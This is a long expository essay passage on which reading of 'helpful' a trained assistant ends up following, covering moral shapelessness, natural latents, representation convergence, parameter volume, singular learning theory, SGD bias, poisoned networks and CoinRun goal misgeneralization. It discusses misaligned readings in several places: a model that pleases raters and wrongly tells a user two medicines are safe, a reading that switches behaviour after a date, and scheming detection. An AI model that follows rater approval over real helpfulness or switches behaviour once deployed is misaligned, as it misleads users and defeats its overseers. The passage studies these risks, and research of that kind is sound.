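Some evaluative words seem simple. Tenenbaum uses "healthy levels" of cholesterol and insulin as an example of a concept people could learn from a few cases. If each level is healthy between a minimum and a maximum, the healthy combinations form a rectangle on a graph of the two levels. A learner who assumes a rectangle needs to find only four numbers, the minimum and maximum for each level.

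The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative words in general are not like this. We could describe every act that a community has called kind, without using evaluative words, to an outsider who doesn't share or understand the community's concerns. The acts might include lending money, refusing to lend it, and saying nothing at a funeral. McDowell saw no reason to assume that these acts have anything in common at that level of description, and if they don't, the outsider can't tell which new acts the community will call kind. P. S.-H. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines the *shapeless thesis* as the claim that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural commonality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this line of thought back to Aristotle, who said that moral generalisations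 hold only "for the most part".

If the thesis is true of "helpful", any measure based on simplicity at the descriptive level gives H very little weight. It would give far more to L, the reading based on length, because L has an obvious shape.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They agree that further descriptive details can repeatedly reverse a moral verdict. Breaking a promise looks wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that it also caused many deaths. But people learn moral words from a finite number of cases and then largely agree on how to apply them to new ones. If the cases shared no pattern, learners would have nothing to extend to new cases. So there must be a pattern at the descriptive level, even if nobody can state it.

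There are about a million ways to label twenty cases "kind" or "not kind", so a learner who relies on the labels can end up with at most about a million readings. If children do learn "kind" from about twenty examples, its meaning must be among the limited number of readings they were already disposed to reach.

That is a good argument that the learner's prior favours the right reading, but it doesn't show that an outsider could see the pattern. Perhaps the learner finds it by imagining how she would feel, just as someone can sort jokes into funny and unfunny without a theory of humour. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling argument against shapelessness, and that it remains a live option.

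The dispute gets smaller if we allow descriptions of people. Human brains are finite, so "what people with brains like ours would call kind" has a finite description, however long. If a learner already has a model of people, the conditional description length of "kind" given that model can be short. This is awkward for alignment, though, because a description that depends on people's verdicts is closer to A than to H.

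### Moral Twin Earth

If the intended reading depends on how people use a word, different patterns of use could produce different intended readings. In the 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this possibility to argue against combining two views. The first is that moral properties are natural, in the ordinary sense that science could study them. The second is that a word refers to whatever property its use is causally linked to in the right way.

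1. On Earth, the use of "right" is causally linked to one property, such as producing good consequences.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to guide and criticise action, but their use is linked to another property, such as conforming to certain duties.
3. By the causal theory, the two words refer to different properties. When we say an act is right and our twins say it isn't, both sides can be correct.
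4. But it seems obvious that we would be disagreeing.

Reference magnetism could let both communities' moral words refer to the same property despite their different habits. Mokriski (2020) explains in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* that several philosophers have suggested there is a highly elite moral property, a moral "joint in nature", to which both communities' words would refer. If they are right, the meaning of "helpful" could stay the same despite many of the mistakes trainers make.

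The solution assumes that such a property exists, and a shapeless property would be a poor candidate unless moral properties can be elite without having a simple description in other terms. Other replies don't need magnets. Väyrynen (2018) argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that the original causal theory was never vulnerable, because it includes an epistemic constraint on what a word can refer to. Williams (2018) explains the stability of "wrong" in *Normative Reference Magnets* through *radical interpretation*, which assigns a speaker's words the meanings that make best sense of the speaker.

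Even if a moral magnet exists, it can't change what an assistant does. Suppose a system approves of exactly the answers that convince raters. If magnetism makes its internal "helpful" refer to real helpfulness, the system has false beliefs about what is helpful. Without magnetism, it has true beliefs about what raters approve of. Either way, it tells the user that the two medicines are safe.

### Natural latents

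Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which different minds must share a concept. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must do most of the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they prove a result about *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

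Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about both, but they may use entirely different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

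- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so no uncertainty about it remains:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

(*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.) The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the state of one chunk from the detailed state of another some distance away.

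Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ in Bob's model. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's variable because redundancy means that both X₁ and X₂ contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latent variables give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

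Both results still hold under small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and knowing the second majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

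The theorems don't show that "helpful" or "good" names a natural latent. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, so for each word somebody has to find the parts of the world over which it meets the conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and orange-ness rest on more complicated structures made of several natural latents, but this is an expectation and a research plan. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the theory explains a lot about which information has to be passed around and much less about how to represent it.

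Helpfulness is not a natural latent under the obvious choices of observables. We can't tell whether an answer is helpful from one part of it alone, because a missing "not" in the last line can turn a good warning into a dangerous one. We could instead let X₁ and X₂ be the grades that two raters give to the same answer. If the raters always agree, their shared verdict, A, is a natural latent, because we can infer it from either grade and nothing else connects the grades. But when both raters mistake an unhelpful answer for a helpful one, we can't tell from either grade that it was unhelpful, so H fails the redundancy condition. H would do better if the observables were a pharmacologist's report and the patient's health a week later. The concept that the theorem guarantees therefore depends on which observables we choose.

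A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that concepts such as "love" and "humor" may be natural only for minds built like ours. The things people care about, such as friends and trees, might all be natural latents while the way people rank them is not. The guarantee is also only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, however complicated, so it doesn't settle whether an honest translator is simpler than a simulator of human beliefs.

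### Whether different models converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite the apparent convergence of neural networks as evidence that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. The best-known version of the convergence claim is Huh and colleagues' 2024 *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models become more alike internally as they become more capable. To test it, researchers give two models the same inputs and record each model's internal activity as a list of numbers. They can then check whether inputs that are close neighbours in one model are also neighbours in the other, or use a global score such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs.

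*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and says it extends across architectures and kinds of data, and even to the human brain. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue for a more limited version of the hypothesis. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they shuffled the data to work out how high the scores would be by chance, and found that larger models get inflated scores. After they corrected for this, the rise in CKA with scale largely disappeared, while the rise in agreement about neighbours remained. As models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not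 in how close they place them. The most recent paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), replies that the correction can remove the global trend. Researchers often report the best match over many pairs of layers, and adjusting for that maximum can produce the drop. The paper regards global convergence as an open question.

Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Chance can inflate CKA, so the high score for random weights is partly a reason to be cautious about the method. The paper also found that models converged mainly in how they process their inputs, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *Architecture-Dependent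 Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Three grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with different wording, which suggests that the models share statistics of text more than a grasp of meaning.

Agreement about neighbours is still evidence that trained models don't pick their groupings at random from all the possible ones, so it counts against giving every reading equal weight. It does much less to distinguish H from A. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence doesn't determine what a representation is about, and connects this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. If something in an animal's brain responds to cows and also to horses on dark nights, we can describe it as representing cows, with occasional errors, or as correctly representing "cow or horse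 in the dark". Two language models might likewise share a feature that responds to good advice and to bad advice that sounds good. Both learned from human writing, so they could easily have picked up the same confusion.

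## The share of random networks that follow a reading

The similarities between trained models suggest that they favour some readings over others, but don't show how strongly. One way to find out is to look at networks before training. A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers start by drawing each parameter at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose we drew billions of networks this way and, without training them, noted which reading of "helpful" each one followed. The fraction that followed a given reading would be that reading's *parameter volume*.

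The network's design and the distribution of its starting parameters determine every volume, so this measure, unlike the universal prior, doesn't require choosing a programming language.

### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. If θ is a random draw from the starting distribution, the parameter volume of a function *f* is

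$$V(f) = \Pr(f_\theta = f)$$

Many parameter settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Drawing parameters at random therefore differs from drawing functions at random.

A network with one neuron is enough to show the difference. Its only input, *x*, is 0 before a certain date and 1 afterwards, and it outputs "helpful" when

$$wx + b > 0$$

where *w* and *b* are independent draws from the same bell curve. Before the date this requires *b* > 0, and afterwards it requires *w* + *b* > 0. There are four possible functions, so equal weights would give each of them 25%. But if we plot *w* against *b*, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the two conditions cut the plane into two wedges of 135° and two of 45°.

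| Function | Wedge | Volume | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "helpful" | 135° | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| never "helpful" | 135° | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| "helpful" until the date | 45° | 1/8 | 3 |
| "helpful" from the date on | 45° | 1/8 | 3 |

A rule whose output never changes has three times the volume of one whose output changes at the date. If *b* is positive, for example, the output changes only if *w* is negative and larger in size than *b*.

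The last column expresses each volume *V* as a description length of −log₂ *V* bits. This length depends on the network's design, just as the universal prior depends on the programming language.

### Seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured volumes for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and it can compute nearly all of them. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function came up.

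If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The frequencies closely matched a simple law in which the *r*-th most common function has probability

$$\frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

so the most common one has a probability of about 1.1%. Extended to all 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions, this law implies that the most common function is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the rarest. That figure is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can directly show a range of only about 10¹⁰.

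To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and computed its *Lempel–Ziv complexity*. This roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string, an idea that file compression programs also use. Every function that came up often had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The pattern agrees with a general bound on such maps,

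$$V(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. This is only an upper limit. A complicated function can't have a large volume, but a simple one can still have a small volume, so showing that H is simple wouldn't show that many random networks follow it.

The same preference appeared in larger networks that classify images. Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the correct labels with random ones, and the estimated probability that a random network would produce the whole set fell by many orders of magnitude. So labels that follow a pattern have far more volume than random labels, a difference that is lost when functions are only counted.

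Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the effect of weakening this preference for simplicity. They used seven inputs again, but with a ten-layer network whose preference weakens when the starting parameters come from a wider bell curve. They trained networks to get 64 of the 128 possible input combinations right and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training labels, and picking one at random does no better than guessing. With the narrow curve, networks did well on simple target functions. With a curve eight times as wide, they did much worse on simple targets and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Networks did not do well on very complex targets with either curve.

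Even with the wide curve, where the preference for simple functions was "weak", the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows like 2ᴷ with complexity *K*. If each function of complexity *K* has a volume of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity gets about the same total volume. Mingard and colleagues found that this was nearly true with the narrow curve.

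If the volume instead falls only as 2^(−0.9*K*), a function of complexity 20 is 2⁹⁰ times as likely as one of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so as a group they are 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as likely as those of complexity 20.

So H, like the aligned objective in Hubinger's example, could be more likely than each misaligned reading but less likely than all of them combined. This depends on how quickly each reading's volume falls as readings get more complex, compared with how quickly the number of readings grows.

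### The volume around a trained network

We can't count random draws for a large network because any particular trained network would take far too long to come up. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network and measure the region around it in which behaviour stays nearly the same. They compare output probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and allow an average of up to 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The *local volume* is the probability that random starting parameters fall in this region.

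Their method has four steps.

1. Pick a random direction and move away from the trained parameters in a straight line.
2. Find the distance *r* at which the behaviour has changed by 0.01 nats.
3. Repeat this for many directions. With *N* parameters, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of *r* to the power of *N*.
4. Replace ordinary volume with probability under the starting distribution.

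The fourth step is needed because some regions have infinite ordinary volume. Scherlis and Belrose give the example of pixels that no test image uses. The parameters attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on the test images.

The exponent *N* causes the main difficulty. With a million parameters, a direction in which *r* is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. A few very long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume. Random sampling almost always misses them, so the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the oversampling. They find these directions using statistics that Adam, a common training algorithm, has already collected. Even the improved estimates are almost certainly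 too low.

They tried the method on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Listing its roughly 31 million parameters at 32 bits each takes only about a billion bits, which is one reason to suspect that the true probability is much larger.

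To see how volume relates to bad generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with a *poisoned* one, which was trained to do well on the training images and badly on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network did well on the training images but worse than the normal network on new ones. Its estimated local volume was also smaller, even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks performed alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its results on ordinary test images and on the poison set diverged sharply.

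This is what we'd expect if learning to fail on particular images takes extra bits. But the evidence is limited, because both figures are lower bounds and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far either is from the true value. The result is also weak evidence about late switches, as is the rarity of ordinary overfitting, because a late switch may need only one simple condition. Scherlis and Belrose hope volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this.

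A local volume also covers only one region, and many regions can follow the same reading. Rearranging the 40 neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to do it. The volume of H would be the total volume of all these copies and of every unrelated way of computing H.

### Fit and complexity

*Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how training examples change the weight of a region of parameter space. A region's *free energy* after *n* examples is approximately

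$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

and its posterior weight is proportional to e^(−*F*), so lower free energy means more weight. *L* is the loss at the best point in the region, meaning the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to each correct label. The logarithms are natural ones.

The *learning coefficient* λ measures how quickly the volume shrinks as we demand a better fit. The volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε to the power of λ, so halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2 to the power of λ, or λ bits. Take a network with two parameters and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is *w*₁², the second parameter doesn't affect it, so the settings form a strip of width 2√ε and λ = ½. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the general rule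 that λ is less than half the number of parameters whenever the best settings form a curve or surface rather than isolated points.

The λ log *n* term arises in three steps.

1. After *n* examples, a network with an average loss ε above the minimum has lost a factor of e^(−*n*ε) relative to the best one.
2. Networks more than about 1/*n* above the minimum therefore have little weight left.
3. The volume within 1/*n* of the minimum is about *n*^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ log *n*.

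Suppose two readings fit equally well, but the simpler one's λ is lower by 2. After a million examples, the formula favours the simpler reading by 10⁶ squared, or 10¹², to 1. Its advantage in free energy is 2 log 10⁶, or about 27.6, so the more complex reading is favoured only if its average loss is lower by more than 27.6 divided by a million, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. A few labels can make that difference. Suppose the complex reading's network is almost certain of every correct label, while the simpler one's gives a few of them a probability of only 1%. Each of these labels adds about 4.6 to the simpler reading's total loss, so six in a million cancel its advantage, and with a seventh the complex reading is favoured by about 100 to 1.

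Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one. If the aligned solution fits better, it is eventually favored, but the misaligned one can be favored for a long time first. If λ differs by 2 and loss by 10⁻⁴, the misaligned solution is favored until about 250,000 examples. They share Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex, and argue that a shortcut that works on most training examples may well be simpler. That is plausible, but they don't measure λ for any aligned or misaligned solution.

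If two solutions fit equally well, more examples increase the simpler one's lead. This is consistent with the rule that two readings which fit all the labels keep their starting ratio, because that rule applies to exact functions, which either fit a label or don't. The free-energy formula describes regions of networks that only approximately follow a reading. As examples accumulate, the less accurate networks lose weight, and a region with a higher λ loses volume faster.

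Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained 100 small networks, built like language models, to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correct. The training data left out sequences such as "())(", whose opening and closing brackets are equal in number but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit every label. *Nested* accepts only properly matched brackets, while *Equal-Count* accepts any sequence with as many opening brackets as closing ones. Most of the networks learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the missing sequences, scored by the Nested rule, was 31%.

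Wang and Murfet then added more training examples on which both rules agree. They chose one set to raise λ for Nested, and measurements confirmed that it did, while barely changing λ for Equal-Count. All 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. They intended another set to raise λ for Equal-Count, but it lowered λ for both rules, more so for Nested, and average accuracy on the missing sequences rose to 50%. So examples that fit both readings can still influence which one a network learns. This could be useful for alignment, though we have no exact rule for "helpful" to check the result against, as we do for brackets.

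The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one that doesn't grow with *n*. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that all these terms can compete. In the case with a million examples, an advantage of 10¹² is only about 40 bits, which is tiny beside the 1.2 billion bits estimated for Pythia. If the two regions' constant terms differ by more than 40 bits, λ alone gives the wrong answer. Assistants also learn through RLHF, which is reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

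### H, A, L and S as volumes

The one-neuron network gives an exact ratio for a miniature version of H and the late-switching reading S. Let H be "always helpful" and S be "helpful until the date". A "helpful" label from before the date rules out the other two functions, and among the random networks that remain, H is three times as common as S. More labels from before the date don't change this ratio.

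But the odds depend on how the network receives the date. If the input after the date is 10 instead of 1, H's lead drops to about 1.1 to 1. If it is 0.1, the lead grows to about 31 to 1. Goodman's problem of choosing a vocabulary thus becomes an engineering question about how the network receives the date. That question has an answer for any given network, but the answer needn't favour H by much. The Kraft inequality doesn't help either, because a network that follows S doesn't have to contain a complete copy of H with a switch added.

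The experiments with seven inputs don't show how S would fare in a larger network, because their training examples were sampled from all possible cases, whereas S separates everything seen in training from everything that comes later. One could test this by treating one of the seven inputs as the date and training only on the 64 cases where it is 0.

L, the reading based on length, probably has much more volume than H, because a network can estimate length without understanding the answer. But a single short answer with a good grade still rules L out.

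No calculation comparable to the one-neuron case exists for H and A, the reading based on the rater's approval. Researchers have estimated volumes for small logical functions, image classifiers and a small language model, but there is no known measurement for "helpful" or any other evaluative word. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger said he would be happy to apply counting arguments to the parameter space of real networks, but that we don't understand that space well enough to do so effectively. Belrose replied that the correct measure is the distribution from which engineers draw the starting parameters, and that using it isn't really a counting argument because it doesn't appeal to indifference.

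Belrose is right about which distribution to use for a network that starts from random parameters. That distribution gives every region a finite weight and describes something engineers do. But Hubinger's objection still applies to H and A. Both readings require a network that understands language and knows something about medicines, so only the difference in bits between them matters. A difference of 50 bits would be decisive, but it is only 15 orders of magnitude, and individual samples in Scherlis and Belrose's method vary by thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude. The method would have to become far more precise to detect such a difference.

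The free-energy formula gives A one clear advantage, because A also fits the rater's mistakes. Suppose H's λ is lower by 2, but a network following H assigns 1% probability to each label the rater got wrong. After a million labels, seven such mistakes are enough to give A the lower free energy.

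## What gradient descent picks when it starts from nothing

Nobody builds an assistant by drawing random networks until one fits the labels. Engineers draw one random network and train it, usually with some version of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). SGD takes a small batch of examples, works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on that batch, moves all the parameters one step in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are random, so repeating the same training gives a range of results. The *training measure* of a reading R is the probability that a run ends on it:

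$$T(R) = \Pr(\text{training ends on a network that follows } R)$$

Every run ends somewhere, so these weights add up to 1. This measure bears more directly than the earlier ones on what a company's next training run will produce. It already takes the labels into account, so it corresponds to a posterior weight. But the ratio between the weights of two readings that fit every label can change during training, because each step moves the parameters even when it rules out no readings.

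### One neuron, four procedures

The single neuron from the discussion of parameter volume shows how much the two measures can differ. It outputs "helpful" when *wx* + *b* > 0, where *x* is 0 before the date and 1 from then on. Of the random networks that fit one "helpful" label from before the date, a quarter follow S ("helpful until the date") and the rest follow H ("always helpful").

Now suppose we train the neuron on that label, with the starting values of *w* and *b* drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Since *x* is 0 in the only example, changing *w* doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves *w* at its starting value and only raises *b*. The neuron ends on S if *w* is negative and larger in size than the final *b*.

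| Procedure | Share that ends on S |
|---|---|
| draw random networks and keep those that fit | 25% |
| train in tiny steps, stop once the label is right | 37.5% |
| train in steps that add 1 to *b*, stop once the label is right | 27% |
| train until *b* reaches 3 | 0.1% |

Half of all runs start with a negative *b*. With tiny steps, these runs end with *b* just above zero, where any negative *w* produces S, so S comes up more often than it does among random networks. Larger steps carry *b* further above zero, so a slightly negative *w* no longer produces S. Training long after the label is right raises *b* so far that *w* hardly ever outweighs it. S's share varies by a factor of more than 250 across these procedures, even though none of them includes an example that separates H from S.

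Step size matters for another reason in larger networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. Bouncing carries the parameters out of a narrow region more easily than out of a wide one. This could help generalisation if good solutions lie in flat valleys and bad ones in sharp ravines, a view that *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) reports. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which SGD would match Bayesian sampling, which weights each region by its volume and its fit. The noise in the steps would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point, and the step size would have to be exactly right. Real training doesn't meet this condition, so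 evidence for any match has to come from experiments.

Networks also learn some features before others, whereas random draws have no such order. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites evidence that networks learn *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, before high-frequency ones. Once an early feature predicts nearly every label, the loss is small, and so are the steps that would have developed a harder feature.

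### Training compared with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two measures directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping when it got all 10,000 training images right. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images, and repeated the whole process a million times. Two runs counted as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers. For comparison, they drew a million samples of random networks that fit the same labels, using an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

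About 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets of answers are possible. The same few tens of sets accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples, and each set's probabilities in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the random ones 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing and for film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is there before training starts. The training settings made smaller differences. In one series, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.1% to 2.7%, and quadrupling the step size then reduced it to 2.1%.

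The match became much weaker when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The trained networks then got 13.4% of the test images wrong, against 5.8% for the random networks. Functions that turned up in both samples accounted for 99.3% of the random networks but only 24.3% of the trained ones. People often disagree about how helpful an answer is, so graded answers may resemble this noisy case more than the correctly labelled digits.

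In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues searched for networks without using gradients. They tested "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network gets every training label right, and pattern search, which tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that help. With few training examples, they found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Their conference slides show guess and check on only 16 images of two digits, and the other gradient-free methods on up to 1,000 images. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, guess and check would take about 65,000 draws for 16 labels and about 10³⁰ for 100.

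Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also worked with small samples and got a more mixed result. Making a network wider improved generalisation only under SGD, so they attribute the benefit to the training method. Making it deeper hurt trained and random networks about equally, which they attribute to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified model in which a product of matrices has to match limited data about an unknown matrix. It proves that guess and check generalises worse in this model as width increases, which agrees with Peleg and Hein, but better as depth increases, which doesn't match their experiments.

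The newest theoretical result favours random draws again. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks parameters uniformly from all those that fit the data, within fixed bounds. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* computes the true rule, and the learner uses a large network of width *W* and depth *D*. After *n* examples, the share of new cases that the learner gets wrong is at most about

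$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The small network can sit inside the large one in exponentially many ways, so networks that compute the true rule take up most of the volume. With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters.

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt some of the labels, which the learner must then fit. The learner still does well on new cases if the corrupted share is small enough. In the proof, a small network fits each corrupted label with a narrow spike and follows the true rule everywhere else. So a learner can fit arbitrary exceptions without losing the rule around them, which favors H if the rater's mistakes are arbitrary.

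The theorem is less reassuring about A, the reading based on the rater's approval. It also holds if A is the true rule, in which case no labels are corrupted. If H is the true rule, each of the rater's mistakes counts as a corrupted label, and the guaranteed error rate stays above the share of mistakes. A network that follows A exactly can therefore satisfy both guarantees. S can satisfy them too, because they cover only new cases from the same source as the training examples, and none of those come from after the switch. The digit experiments have the same limit, since networks that differ only outside the test set count as one function.

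### Poisoned networks

Networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly, so what they can express doesn't alone explain good generalisation. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of images. The resulting *poisoned* networks got nearly all the training images right but less than 53% of new test images, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary SGD fit the training images equally well and got 98.5% of the test images right. Many poisoned networks were also close to the path that ordinary training took through parameter space.

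So bad networks that fit the data exist and are easy to reach deliberately, but ordinary training still doesn't find them. This agrees with Scherlis and Belrose's finding that their own poisoned network had a smaller estimated volume than a normal one. But a poisoned network fails an ordinary test, which A and S would pass, so the experiment gives no evidence about how often training ends on either of them.

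### A simple feature can displace an accurate one

This suggests that training from scratch favours simple rules. Whether it favours the intended rule depends on whether a simpler one also predicts the labels. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew which features predicted the labels. Each example was a list of numbers with a positive or negative label. In the simple feature, one cut on the number line separated the positive examples from the negative ones. In each complex feature, positive and negative examples alternated along the line in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Each feature alone was enough to predict every label.

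To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. They then measured how well the network ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One test had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the score at 1.0, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to 0.5. If we had counted the features and weighted them equally, we'd have put the odds at 249 to 1 that the network would use a complex one.

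When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The same preference for the simple feature appeared with pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. All four large image networks they tested relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only those. Shah and colleagues also prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a complex feature hardly move from their starting values.

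In their most worrying experiment, they blurred the simple feature for 10% of the examples, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks kept using the simple feature. They got about 95% of new examples right but between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the feature got wrong.

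This matters for L, the reading on which long answers are helpful. A single short answer with a good grade rules out L as an exact rule, but a network can learn "long answers, plus these exceptions" and treat new answers much as L does. Program length and parameter volume both penalize such lists of exceptions, but in the experiment with the blurred feature, trained networks learned the exceptions and still didn't learn the accurate rule. Neither ensembles of several networks nor adversarial training, which adds examples altered to cause mistakes, solved the problem.

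These are artificial datasets, chosen because their features are easy to rank by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and give one only for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has ranked H and L by simplicity, though it would be surprising if H were simpler for a network that starts with no language training.

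### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found a similar preference in game-playing agents. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

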